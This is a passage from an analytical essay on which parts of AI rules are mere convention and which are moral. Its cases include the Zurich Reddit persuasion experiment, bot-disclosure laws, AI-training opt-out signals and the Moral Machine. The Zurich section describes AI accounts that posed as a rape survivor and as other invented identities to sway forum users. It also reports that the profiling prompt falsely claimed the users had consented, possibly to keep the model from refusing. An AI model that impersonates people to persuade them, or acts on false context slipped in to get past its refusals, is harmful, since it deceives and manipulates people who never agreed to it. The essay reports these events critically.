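Even an excellent study would not settle the moral questions. Suppose it found that, of 10 million adults who used the feature, 98% were unharmed or slightly happier and 2% became seriously dependent. OpenAI would then have to choose between disappointing 9.8 million people and endangering 200,000, or look for safeguards that help the second group without driving away the first. If the study found no harm, people who consider erotica degrading would still object to it, and a liberal would not have needed the study to conclude that adults may read it.

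OpenAI should therefore state in advance what finding would lead it to launch the feature or abandon it. Otherwise it could call for more research while a launch looked unprofitable, then stop calling for it once the market improved. This concern is reasonable because the company shelved the plan while dropping several other products to concentrate on its main business. When AFP asked about the decision, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add". The research on attachment is also needed for the ChatGPT people already use, even if OpenAI never launches an adult mode.

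## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and the duty not to deceive

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI is on people who had not agreed to take part and did not know they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

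### How the experiment worked

The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automatic process. Software chose posts that a language model could answer without knowing recent events, and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also got another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the model had been trained on comments that had won deltas. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

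Many of the comments claimed a made-up identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man", and a third that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity. They used an AI model to label the comments, but found no systematic errors when they checked a sample of 100.

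| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers randomised posts among the AI conditions, but the human commenters chose which posts to answer. The researchers also left out posts that users later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the study had no controls for other bots, so some of the users who changed their minds may have been bots themselves. A delta is also a public gesture that may not reflect a lasting change of view.

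Personalised replies did about one percentage point better than generic ones, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The researchers had profiled strangers for no measurable gain, though they couldn't have known that beforehand.

The researchers reported that forum users never suspected AI had written the comments. But Reddit soon "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts, making them invisible to other users, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

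### The committee's advice and the aftermath

A Zurich ethics committee received the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it, but their draft said that the committee had approved the study. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), say in *META* that the researchers also switched from the arguments about values in their original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

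The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum on 26 April. The university initially defended publication, writing that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

The principal investigator received a formal warning. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university maintained that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

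The researchers at first defended their work. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The comments are still available because Reddit let the moderators release an archive, which Jaidka and Ahmed's study uses.

### What would be wrong without the forum's rule

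In their message to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the topic was so important that the study was necessary "even if it meant disobeying the rules". This makes it sound as if they had only broken a convention, and for a good reason. Critics such as Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, objected instead to manipulating people through deception and without consent.

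To see which description is better, suppose that neither the forum nor Reddit had any rule about bots or false identities. The researchers would have disobeyed nobody. But someone who posted about sexual violence against men would still have read testimony from a survivor who did not exist, and might have changed his mind because of it. The researchers would still have profiled people and experimented on them without asking. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), adds that the bots misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated. This objection would apply equally without the rules.

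The rule does make a difference to the other 57% of comments, which claimed no identity. The quality of an argument about teachers' pay doesn't depend on who wrote it. On a forum where bots were allowed and common, posting that argument without a label would withhold something, but it would hardly be a lie. The ban gave members a reason to assume that every unlabelled comment came from a person, and the researchers took advantage of that assumption. This is another case of Monti's triggering, because a local rule changed what readers had reason to infer from an unlabelled comment, and an older duty not to mislead people then applied to it.

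Some critics take the rule-breaking more seriously than the researchers did. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the issue was not only deception but also wilfully breaking rules on which a community had built its trust. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still believe they were talking to humans on the forum, and whether it could serve its purpose if they didn't. So the researchers made the first error in two ways. They apologised for breaking a rule when they had also lied to people, and they underestimated what the rule protected.

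### When researchers may deceive people

The researchers had a serious case for experimenting on people without their consent. Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, which may have made them more or less resistant to persuasion. Propagandists don't ask for consent, so an experiment on people who have consented can't fully show what propagandists could achieve. If bots can sway people on a real forum, platforms and governments need to know. The posters had also invited strangers to change their minds. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated, still thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

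Research ethics doesn't forbid all deception. The American Psychological Association's code, for example, permits deception if a study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Under the code, researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data.

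The experiment may have met the condition about value, though its weak comparison with humans counts against this. It did worse on the other conditions. Telling a false story of rape to somebody discussing sexual violence carries an obvious risk of distress. The researchers told the moderators what they had done, but posters learned of it only from the moderators' announcement, if at all.

Several later studies show how much researchers can learn from people who have agreed to take part:

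- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), volunteers debated without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.
- For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a hidden incentive, obtained consent to the study beforehand and revealed the incentive at the end.
- The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and people who had heard false claims got a corrective briefing before they left.

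All these volunteers knew they were in a study, so the Zurich researchers could reply that none of this work shows how people respond when they are using Reddit normally. But the researchers could have come closer to those conditions without lying to anyone who hadn't agreed to it, by asking forum members to join a study in which a few replies to their posts over the next year might come from an AI with an invented background. After some months, most volunteers would probably have stopped thinking about it.

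The moderators say they would have refused permission for the actual experiment. They might have refused this version too, although they have helped other researchers. A likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask, because it suggests that the people affected would object.

The researchers' instructions to the profiling model, which 404 Media published, falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This suggests that the researchers knew consent mattered, though they may have added the statement only to stop the model from refusing. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who thinks deception in research can be acceptable, asked in The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* whether chatbots have better ethics than universities.

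### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Since the experiment ended, several laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves have taken effect. California has also had a narrower law since 2019.

| Law | In force since | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | People whom a bot would otherwise deceive to make a sale or influence a vote |
| Maine's chatbot law | 24 September 2025 | Consumers who might take a business's chatbot for a human |
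| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Users who might reasonably take the companion for a human |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious |

New York's rule is the most specific about timing. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.law, 2025) requires a spoken or written notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires additional notices for users known to be minors, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS.

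The form of the notice is mostly a convention. "You are chatting with an AI" is as clear as "This is not a human", and a reminder every two and a half hours would work about as well as one every three. But whatever its form, the notice has to inform people effectively. One that scrolls out of sight, as Meta's did in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat, does little to inform a confused man.

The duty behind the notice fails the substitution test. If every company followed a rule allowing bots to pose as people, companies would gain some sales and some lonely customers' attention, and those customers would lose the chance to decide whether to confide in a machine. Houthoff's *AI Act* describes the purpose of the EU rule as preventing deception and letting people make informed decisions, which people had an interest in before legislators passed Article 50.

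The choice of whom a law covers is also substantive, because people outside its scope don't get the notice. Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's law applies only to systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation. Maine's law applies to trade. None of the American laws in the table would clearly have covered a bot that argued about teachers' pay for research. The EU's rule extends to bots on social networks, according to the law firm William Fry, but the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

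The European Commission says providers should read the EU's exception for obvious cases narrowly, because it deprives people of information, and should judge what is obvious by imagining an average person who is reasonably well-informed and observant. But the people most likely to mistake a chatbot for a human are often less observant than that. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider age and disability when a system is meant for people who may be vulnerable, which partly addresses this problem.

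Even a perfect label would prevent only one kind of deception, because a bot labelled as a bot can still invent a study. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters of the Zurich comments referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and they argue that disclosure alone cannot address how such systems build credibility.

### Developers' rules about honesty

The Zurich comments came from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies at the time required disclosure when people were interacting with an automated system. Those policies apply to the people who use a model, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the model itself should behave.

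The January 2026 version of the constitution says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It explicitly rules out white lies and technically true statements meant to mislead. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the assistant not to mislead users by saying something false or leaving out something that would change their understanding. That would seem to cover white lies too, but OpenAI treats the rule as a default that explicit instructions can change, within limits. For instance, a user can ask the model to bluff in a game.

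Many kind people tell a friend that her dull speech went well, so Anthropic is holding Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to. It does so because people need to trust what AI tells them as AI grows more influential. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters everyone learns nothing when it praises her speech. Defenders of white lies can answer that a few people, such as a dying man who wants reassurance, may need comfort more than information. This is an old moral disagreement, and a company can't settle it by writing a rulebook, though it has to choose a rule for its own model.

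Both companies allow role-play. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a part in a story the user has set up does not count as lying. Both say the model must not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, although OpenAI makes an exception if the user has explicitly requested the pretence.

They also let a model keep its instructions confidential. A bank that builds a chatbot on Claude gives it instructions that customers never see. Claude may decline to reveal them, but it should tell customers what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why. It should not deny being Claude. OpenAI's model should refuse to disclose confidential instructions and should neither confirm nor deny what they contain. A customer who hears "I can't discuss other banks' mortgages" knows to look elsewhere. If the chatbot told her, without knowing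 whether it was true, that no other bank offered a better rate, she might stop looking.

These rules would have given the people on r/ChangeMyView little protection. Nobody there asked the bots whether they were human. The model's user was the researcher, who was not deceived, and a model asked for a survivor's story can't easily tell whether the story will appear in a novel or on a forum. A model can be honest with its own user and still help that user deceive someone else. Whether it should help depends on the harm to the person deceived.

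### When a false sentence deceives nobody

The survivor's story would have deceived no one in a novel. In 1785, the philosopher William Paley made a list of harmless falsehoods that included fables, jokes, the compliments at the end of a letter, and a servant telling a visitor that his master is not at home. Paley thought that such statements break no trust because nobody relies on them. Polite visitors in his day knew that "not at home" could mean "not receiving visitors".

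What counts as deception depends a great deal on convention. Lewis thought language itself rests on convention, since other sounds could have had the same meanings if people had used them that way. Conventions also tell listeners when a speaker is making a claim. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't claiming to be a prince, and a poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand is doing what the other players agreed to let her do. A town could have chosen a different polite phrase for turning visitors away, and nobody would have been worse off.

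The convention keeps "not at home" from misleading only those listeners who share it. A foreign visitor who takes the words literally may wait on the step for an hour. If the servant sees that she has misunderstood and repeats them to keep her waiting, he is deceiving her, even though the same words deceived nobody the day before. The convention explains why the words misled her and not the earlier visitor, but not why misleading her is wrong. That depends on what the servant owes her, which the other households in the street couldn't change by agreeing that it's acceptable to deceive foreigners.

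The Zurich researchers knew that the survivor was fictional, but the people who read his story did not. If the moderators had opened a thread where readers knew that any account might be a bot with a made-up past, the same comment would not have been deceptive.

Some readers of Retraction Watch's article argued that Reddit is so full of bots that trust in it was already misplaced. But expecting some deception is different from agreeing to it. Shopkeepers know that forged banknotes circulate, but a customer who pays with one still cheats them. The researchers also reported that no user raised the possibility of AI, which suggests that people on this forum weren't expecting it.

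Role-play is harder to judge, because one side can stop pretending while the other carries on. If a user asks a chatbot to play a ghost and then asks in a trembling voice whether it is real, the question is part of the story. Wongbandue, however, was asking sincerely when he repeatedly questioned Meta's chatbot. After months of role-playing a romance with a chatbot, a user may no longer be sure whether he is asking sincerely, and his agreement at the start is weak evidence of what he believes now. Users and developers could agree on a phrase that always ends the pretence and gets a straight answer. Almost any phrase would work, as long as users knew it.

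## Signal formats, default behaviour and other questions that need agreement

A developer could spend a year testing phrases for ending a chatbot's role-play. The tests might show which phrases users forget or say by accident, but several would work, and more testing wouldn't show that one of them is correct. Continuing to look for the correct phrase would be the reverse error, treating a convention as a substantive question, because users and developers only need to agree on one that works.

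Agreement can also settle the wording that website owners use to say whether their content may be used for AI training. An AI assistant's manners and a self-driving car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash are harder to classify, because agreement can settle only some of the questions they raise.

### Two ways to write the same refusal

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt about thirty years ago. Websites use the file to refuse access to automated programs, but it cannot stop a program that ignores it. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) describes it as a voluntary protocol that relied on a clear signal and good manners.

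A site that wants to stay out of AI training has had to name each company's crawler (the program that collects pages) and add new ones as they appear. A single instruction addressed to every developer would save a lot of work, and engineers have proposed at least two formats for it.

| Proposal | What a site writes to refuse AI training |
|---|---|
| Working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` |
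| An Anthropic engineer, backed by four AI companies | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` followed by `Disallow: /` |

No study could show that one signal format, rather than another, is the correct way for a site to refuse. If every site and crawler switched from one format to another, nobody would be worse off once the switch was complete. Keller and Thomson (2026) recognise this in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, where they call their format "exemplary", meaning only an example, and allow others to replace it as long as the meaning carries over clearly.

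### What held up agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up its working group on AI preferences in January 2025. The group planned one document to define the terms and another to specify how to attach them to a website, and hoped to finish by September. When it called for final objections that month, the objections were so basic that it had to rethink its approach. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows the target date moving from August 2025 to August 2026. The group missed that date as well, and Keller and Thomson's draft of September 2026 still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

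The delay was mostly about what the signals should cover, and very little of it was about how to write them. In July 2025 the participants split over whether a site should be able to refuse "AI use", which happens after training, for instance when a chatbot reads a news story to answer a question. Publishers expected such uses to become central to their business and wanted to control them. Their opponents feared that a broad term would give publishers control that copyright had never given them, especially if a legislature later made the preferences binding. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes the two positions as irreconcilable, and in August the chairs had the term removed.

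Another objection was that AI is a technique, so the group was wrong to ask whether it may process a page. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) compares this to asking whether the programming language Python may process a page. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a newspaper that refused all AI might disappear from search results. The group therefore tried to define terms by purpose, such as training a model or directing readers to a page.

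That helped, but the participants still had to decide where each purpose ended. In April 2026 a poll of the room favoured a definition of "AI training" that covered any AI model, according to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Some participants had worried that a company could train a model to sort pictures and later use it to generate them. By September the definition covered only generative models. A photographer who doesn't want her portraits used to train face-recognition software could have refused under the April wording, but the September draft has no term for refusing that use. But sites could also have used the April wording to withhold material from spam filters and tools that detect images of child abuse.

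Defining "search" caused as much trouble. Publishers want readers to find their articles, but they don't want a summary that makes visiting the page unnecessary. Under the September draft, a service counts as search only if it links to the original page, and summaries don't count. At the April meeting, 75% of those polled wanted to drop the requirement that excerpts be "verbatim", partly so that search services could translate them or read them aloud.

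These definitions fail the substitution test. The group could call the category "training" or "learning" without harming anyone, but the models it includes in the category determine what the photographer may refuse.

"AI use" has returned to the draft in a narrower form that excludes material users provide directly. It is still undecided whether pasting in a link counts as providing the article. Publishers and AI companies are already disputing a version of that question. Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks* reports that SPUR, a coalition of news publishers, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity about assistants that may bypass robots.txt. The companies treat such a visit as the user's own. In its documentation, Anthropic commits its assistant to obeying the file. A reader who wants an article translated and a publisher who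 depends on advertising both have reasonable claims, and choosing a label will not reconcile them.

### Four companies pick a format

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the second format in the table to the IETF as *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Anyone may submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one, according to its status page. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it, and Anthropic had already begun work on doing so. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks their support could make it the standard in practice, whatever the outcome of the official process. She also sees an advantage in the fact that many existing crawlers could read it almost immediately.

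This is hard to fault as a way of choosing a format, since somebody has to go first and a format that the largest developers already read is more useful than a slightly neater one that they don't. But the companies also chose what a site could express. Their line covers training and has no equivalent for search or AI use, although two of the four run nearly the whole web search market. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, told Digiday (*WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*) that announcing support for an unreviewed draft was "the antithesis" of how the IETF works. He also objected that the companies still treat silence as permission, which was the main dispute over Britain's abandoned plan.

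Even with a shared spelling, the line will have different effects at different companies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, Google will normally treat it as a refusal of training and also of grounding in its Gemini app, while Microsoft will treat the two as separate choices. Grounding means giving a model web content to draw on while it answers. A newspaper that uses the line to keep its archive out of training could therefore lose its links in Gemini's answers but keep them in Microsoft's Copilot. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that OpenAI promises to honour refusals of "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower than the draft's definition.

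Some publishers doubt that the companies will comply at all. The measurement firm ScalePost counted about a billion requests by the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publishers' sites and apps in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. Digiday takes this as a sign that crawlers rarely check the file, but that doesn't follow, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch hundreds of pages. The 0.15% also amounts to 1.5 million checks, or nearly 1,000 a day per publisher. The figures don't show whether the crawlers obeyed what they read.

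### An assistant's default manners

An AI assistant also needs default behaviour for when nobody has given it instructions. In German, it has to address a stranger as either *du* or the more formal *Sie*. It also needs a default for whether to use emoji, and whether to offer condolences before explaining how to close a dead relative's bank account. Surveys can measure what users prefer. If 60% of German users prefer *Sie*, that is a good reason to make it the default, but the other 40% are not mistaken.

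People who chat separately with an assistant don't need a common rule, since it can call one of them *du* and another *Sie*. Only the default has to be the same for everyone, and that does little harm if users can change it by asking. But some choices that seem to be only about manner matter morally. An assistant that praises a bad business plan may cost its user his savings, whether or not he enjoys the praise.

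Two developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model. The sample roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could add statements and vote on one another's, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements that had broad support across the two main opinion groups and trained a small model on the resulting constitution.

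About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the assistant accessible to disabled people. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias across nine social categories. The experiment did not give the public control of Claude, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights that came from it.

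For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. The rankings mostly agreed with what OpenAI's Model Spec would recommend. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them, mainly as clarifications. Many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass persuasion. It also postponed a change on erotica for adults.

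Neither company made the reverse error in these exercises, because neither presented the results as a discovery of how an assistant ought to talk. But the exercises weren't agreements either, because each company decided which questions to ask and which answers to adopt, and the participants had no power to hold it to anything. The companies can reasonably reply that they are answerable for what their products do and that a survey panel is not. OpenAI may well have been right about political persuasion, but if so, it was because of the harm such content could do, and a different vote wouldn't have changed that. The public's contribution was closer to advice, which can be valuable, as it was with the principle on disability, where the participants noticed something that Anthropic's staff had neglected.

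### Forty million choices about whom to hit

The Moral Machine was an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes had failed. The player saw two possible crashes and chose who would die. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or not. Sparing one side sometimes required the car to swerve. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

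Players most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They chose the young over the old about three times in four. They also tended to save people of higher status, such as executives, over homeless people. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones. In countries with greater economic inequality, players treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

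A year earlier, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had adopted a rule that conflicts with some of these preferences. Under the rule, a car in an unavoidable crash must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought it might be justifiable to program cars generally to reduce the number of injuries. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also bans weighing lives by personal features.

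Awad and colleagues wanted officials to know how the public might react, for instance to a car that gave children no special protection, but did not argue that governments should obey the players. That is a legitimate use of a survey. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further. They used choices by 1.3 million players to build a system that predicts how each player would vote in a new dilemma and combines those votes into a decision. The system was only a demonstration, but it derived what a car should do from what players chose.

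The clicks can't support that step. The game did not ask players for reasons or show them anyone else's, so a player who spared an executive over a homeless man never had to justify that choice to anyone in his position. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that when people could also choose to treat both sides equally, an option the game lacked, most did so for features such as age and sex. The players were also volunteers, mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so elderly people had little say in a result that went against them. The result was not an agreement either, because the players never consented to be bound by it.

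This case is hard because one part of it does need agreement. Once a law has ruled out choosing by age or status, some of the remaining options may be about equally safe and fair. A common rule for choosing between them would still help, because cyclists and other drivers can react better if every car behaves the same way in such a crash. This rule would be one of Ferreira's limited conventions, and polling another 40 million people to find the right answer would mistake it for a moral question. Whether executives matter more than homeless people is a moral question, so it would be wrong to let the same poll settle it as if it were a convention.

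### When an agreement settles a question

About 30 people attended the IETF group's April 2026 meeting in Toronto in person, and others joined remotely. A participant from EDRLab, which works on digital publishing standards, reported that most of them were Americans with a background in web technology. Remote discussion was hard for people who weren't native speakers of English, and the group needed occasional reminders that other countries have different laws. In the IETF as a whole, 53% of respondents to a 2025 survey came from industry and 9% from civil society (IETF, 2026).

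Who attended the meeting hardly matters for the spelling of `train-ai`, because an illustrator in Brazil can copy the line as easily as a publisher in New York. It matters much more for the meaning of "AI training", because that meaning determines what the illustrator can refuse, and few people in her position would have known the meeting was taking place.

An agreement also means more if the participants could have refused it. In *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, Nottingham (2026) argues that large companies don't have free rein in this process because competitors, technical experts and civil society groups scrutinise their proposals. Nottingham helped run the Toronto meeting, so he has a stake in this view, but the group's history supports it. In September 2025 objectors stopped a text that had seemed close to completion. The delay was hard on publishers, who are still listing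 crawlers one by one, but it showed that participants can refuse a text, which would make a later agreement more meaningful.

Publishers have less power to refuse the four companies' line. A site that dislikes the line can leave it out, but then the site states no shared preference. Blocking the crawlers completely is a stronger refusal, but it would hurt a newspaper that needs to appear in AI answers.

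The people who lose under a rule should also have had a chance to be heard. They don't get a veto, since some rule has to be chosen, but they are entitled to reasons and a way to reopen the question. German pedestrians can read the commission's arguments and vote for a parliament that could change the law. The people represented by the Moral Machine's homeless characters had no comparable way to answer the players.

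How strict the process for reaching agreement should be depends on what the people who don't get their way could lose. Three engineers could fairly choose a file format for everyone if it worked. A decision about which uses of a photograph its owner may refuse needs much wider participation. Even if the players of the Moral Machine had been perfectly representative, heard every objection and voted unanimously, their vote would not have made it right to run over a man because he was poor.

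### What research can still do for a convention

Some conventions work better than others, and people can find out through research which ones work badly. The format in Keller and Thomson's draft, for example, is case-sensitive, so a site owner who typed `Train-AI=n` would have expressed no preference. Researchers could test each of two formats on 200 owners of small websites and count the mistakes. If 12% got the first format wrong and 3% got the second wrong, the group would have a good reason to prefer the second, or to make the first more tolerant of errors.

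Research can also help in the other two cases. Interviews might show that some users read a cheerful emoji as mockery when they have just described a bereavement. Crash simulations might show that a car with failing brakes is more likely to roll over if it swerves. That would be a reason to keep it in its lane that doesn't depend on who is standing there.

These studies look for options that fail, and can stop once those have been ruled out. Further testing may eventually show which of two formats has the lower error rate when the rates are 3.0% and 3.1%, but the delay in agreeing on a shared signal would harm site owners more than the lower rate could help them. The group could toss a coin to choose between the two formats, as long as both let owners refuse the same things.

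## What the cases share and where they differ

A coin toss would be a fair way to choose between two file formats, but not to decide whether a chatbot may pursue a romance with a teenager. Most AI rules that raise a moral question also contain some detail that a coin toss could settle. The table separates the moral question from that detail in nine cases.

| Rule | Conventional part | Moral part | Who bears the cost | Who treated it as a matter of policy or agreement | What exposed the moral part |
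|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophe in California and New York | 50 deaths rather than 60 | Which deaths and losses count together | Victims of repeated smaller attacks | Senator Wiener's office and Governor Hochul | A question at a hearing, and changes between drafts |
| Developers' limits on catastrophic risk | The format for stating a limit | How likely a catastrophe may be, and against what baseline | Everyone exposed, including people who never use AI | Developers, in policies they write themselves | Researchers who graded the policies |
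| Britain's copyright opt-out | How an owner signals refusal | Whether silence is permission | Owners who never hear of the scheme | The British government | Mass objection |
| Training on posts and chats | The wording of the setting | What happens to people who do nothing | Users who never open the settings | Meta, Anthropic and other developers | Privacy campaigners, regulators and a lawsuit |
| Meta's chatbot rulebook | The labels reviewers use | Whether a chatbot may court a child or mislead a patient | Children, and adults who believe the chatbot | Meta's staff and its spokesman | A leak |
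| OpenAI's adult mode | An age limit of 17 or 18 | How much risk to others to accept for adults' freedom | Minors whom the software takes for adults, and users who become dependent | Sam Altman, who compared it with film ratings | Critics and OpenAI's own advisers |
| The Zurich experiment | The form of a label for bots | Whether researchers may deceive people who never agreed to take part | Forum members | The researchers | The researchers' message to the moderators |
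| Signals for refusing AI training | The spelling | What "AI training" covers | Owners who cannot refuse a use outside the definition | Nobody in the working group | Open argument among the engineers |
| Crash rules based on Moral Machine votes | A shared choice among equally fair options | Whether status may decide who dies | Elderly and homeless people | The designers of the voting system | A German ethics commission and later critics |

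The conventional parts of the cases are similar, mostly digits, labels and formats. In five of the nine rows, the main moral choice is about scope or defaults: which deaths count together, which models belong in a baseline, which uses an owner can refuse, or what happens to people who stay silent. These choices are easy to mistake for drafting details because they appear in definitions and settings. Meta's rulebook and the Zurich experiment differ because people objected to what a chatbot or a researcher did to someone, which they could see without reading a definition closely.

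### Patterns that hold only in part

A precise number can lead people to argue about the number and overlook what it counts. The catastrophe laws fit this pattern. A legislator challenged the figure of 100 deaths and it later changed, while the wording that let connected attacks count together disappeared without a public explanation. But a second example is hard to find. The developers' risk policies obscured a moral choice by giving no probability, and the 12% error rate reported for OpenAI's age check drew attention to the minors it would let through. Perhaps the difference is that the 50-death threshold determines when a duty begins, whereas the 12% rate helps people work out how many children a decision affects, but this is only a guess from one example of each.

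The people these rules burden mostly took no part in setting them. Britain is a partial exception because thousands of copyright owners answered the government's consultation, though others hadn't heard of it. Absence is not a sign that a rule has a moral part, since nearly everyone is also absent when engineers choose a spelling.

Apart from Meta's chatbot rules and Britain's opt-out, the moral part of most cases in the table came out through ordinary scrutiny, such as a hearing or a lawsuit. A leak exposed Meta's rulebook, and mass objection helped to stop Britain's opt-out. Thongbue Wongbandue's death showed readers what a deceptive chatbot could do, but the leaked document revealed the rules. The table is a biased sample on this point, because it can't include moral questions that nobody has noticed.

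Two of the cases are poor examples of the first error. The engineers working on training signals argued openly about what owners should be able to refuse. British ministers presented the opt-out as a compromise between two groups' interests, which is not how people defend a mere convention such as driving on the left. They made the narrower mistake of counting silence as permission.

### Four causes of the first error

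Some rule-makers fail to notice that a rule has a moral part. Others notice, but need a line their staff can apply. A company may believe that it should not impose its values on anyone, or it may understand the moral question but answer a different one. It is hard to tell from a press statement which of these causes applies, but they should leave different evidence.

Honest confusion should end soon after someone points it out. But messages in New Mexico's court filing show that Meta employees objected to romantic features more than a year before the leak, and when outsiders complained, the company at first corrected only the passages about children. This makes it less likely that the company as a whole was confused and had merely carried over habits from moderating users' posts, though whoever wrote a particular example may never have heard of the dispute.

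Administrative need explains why a rule has a line, but not always why the line is where it is. One way to check is to look for another line that is just as easy to apply and protects the affected people better. An age limit of 18 is as easy to apply as one of 13, so administrative need doesn't explain Meta's choice. Administrative need is a more plausible explanation in California, where "scheme, or course of conduct" might have given lawyers more to argue about than a single incident does. That explanation would be stronger if drafting notes mentioned this difficulty, and weaker if they mentioned only a company's objections.

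A company that is modest about imposing its values ought to remain so when it is inconvenient. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Altman said the company was not the moral police when he was defending a new feature. Two months earlier he had been proud of not offering a sex bot, although adults were just as entitled to run their own lives then. But OpenAI makes the same argument about its models' behaviour in general, which suggests that it is more than an excuse for one product.

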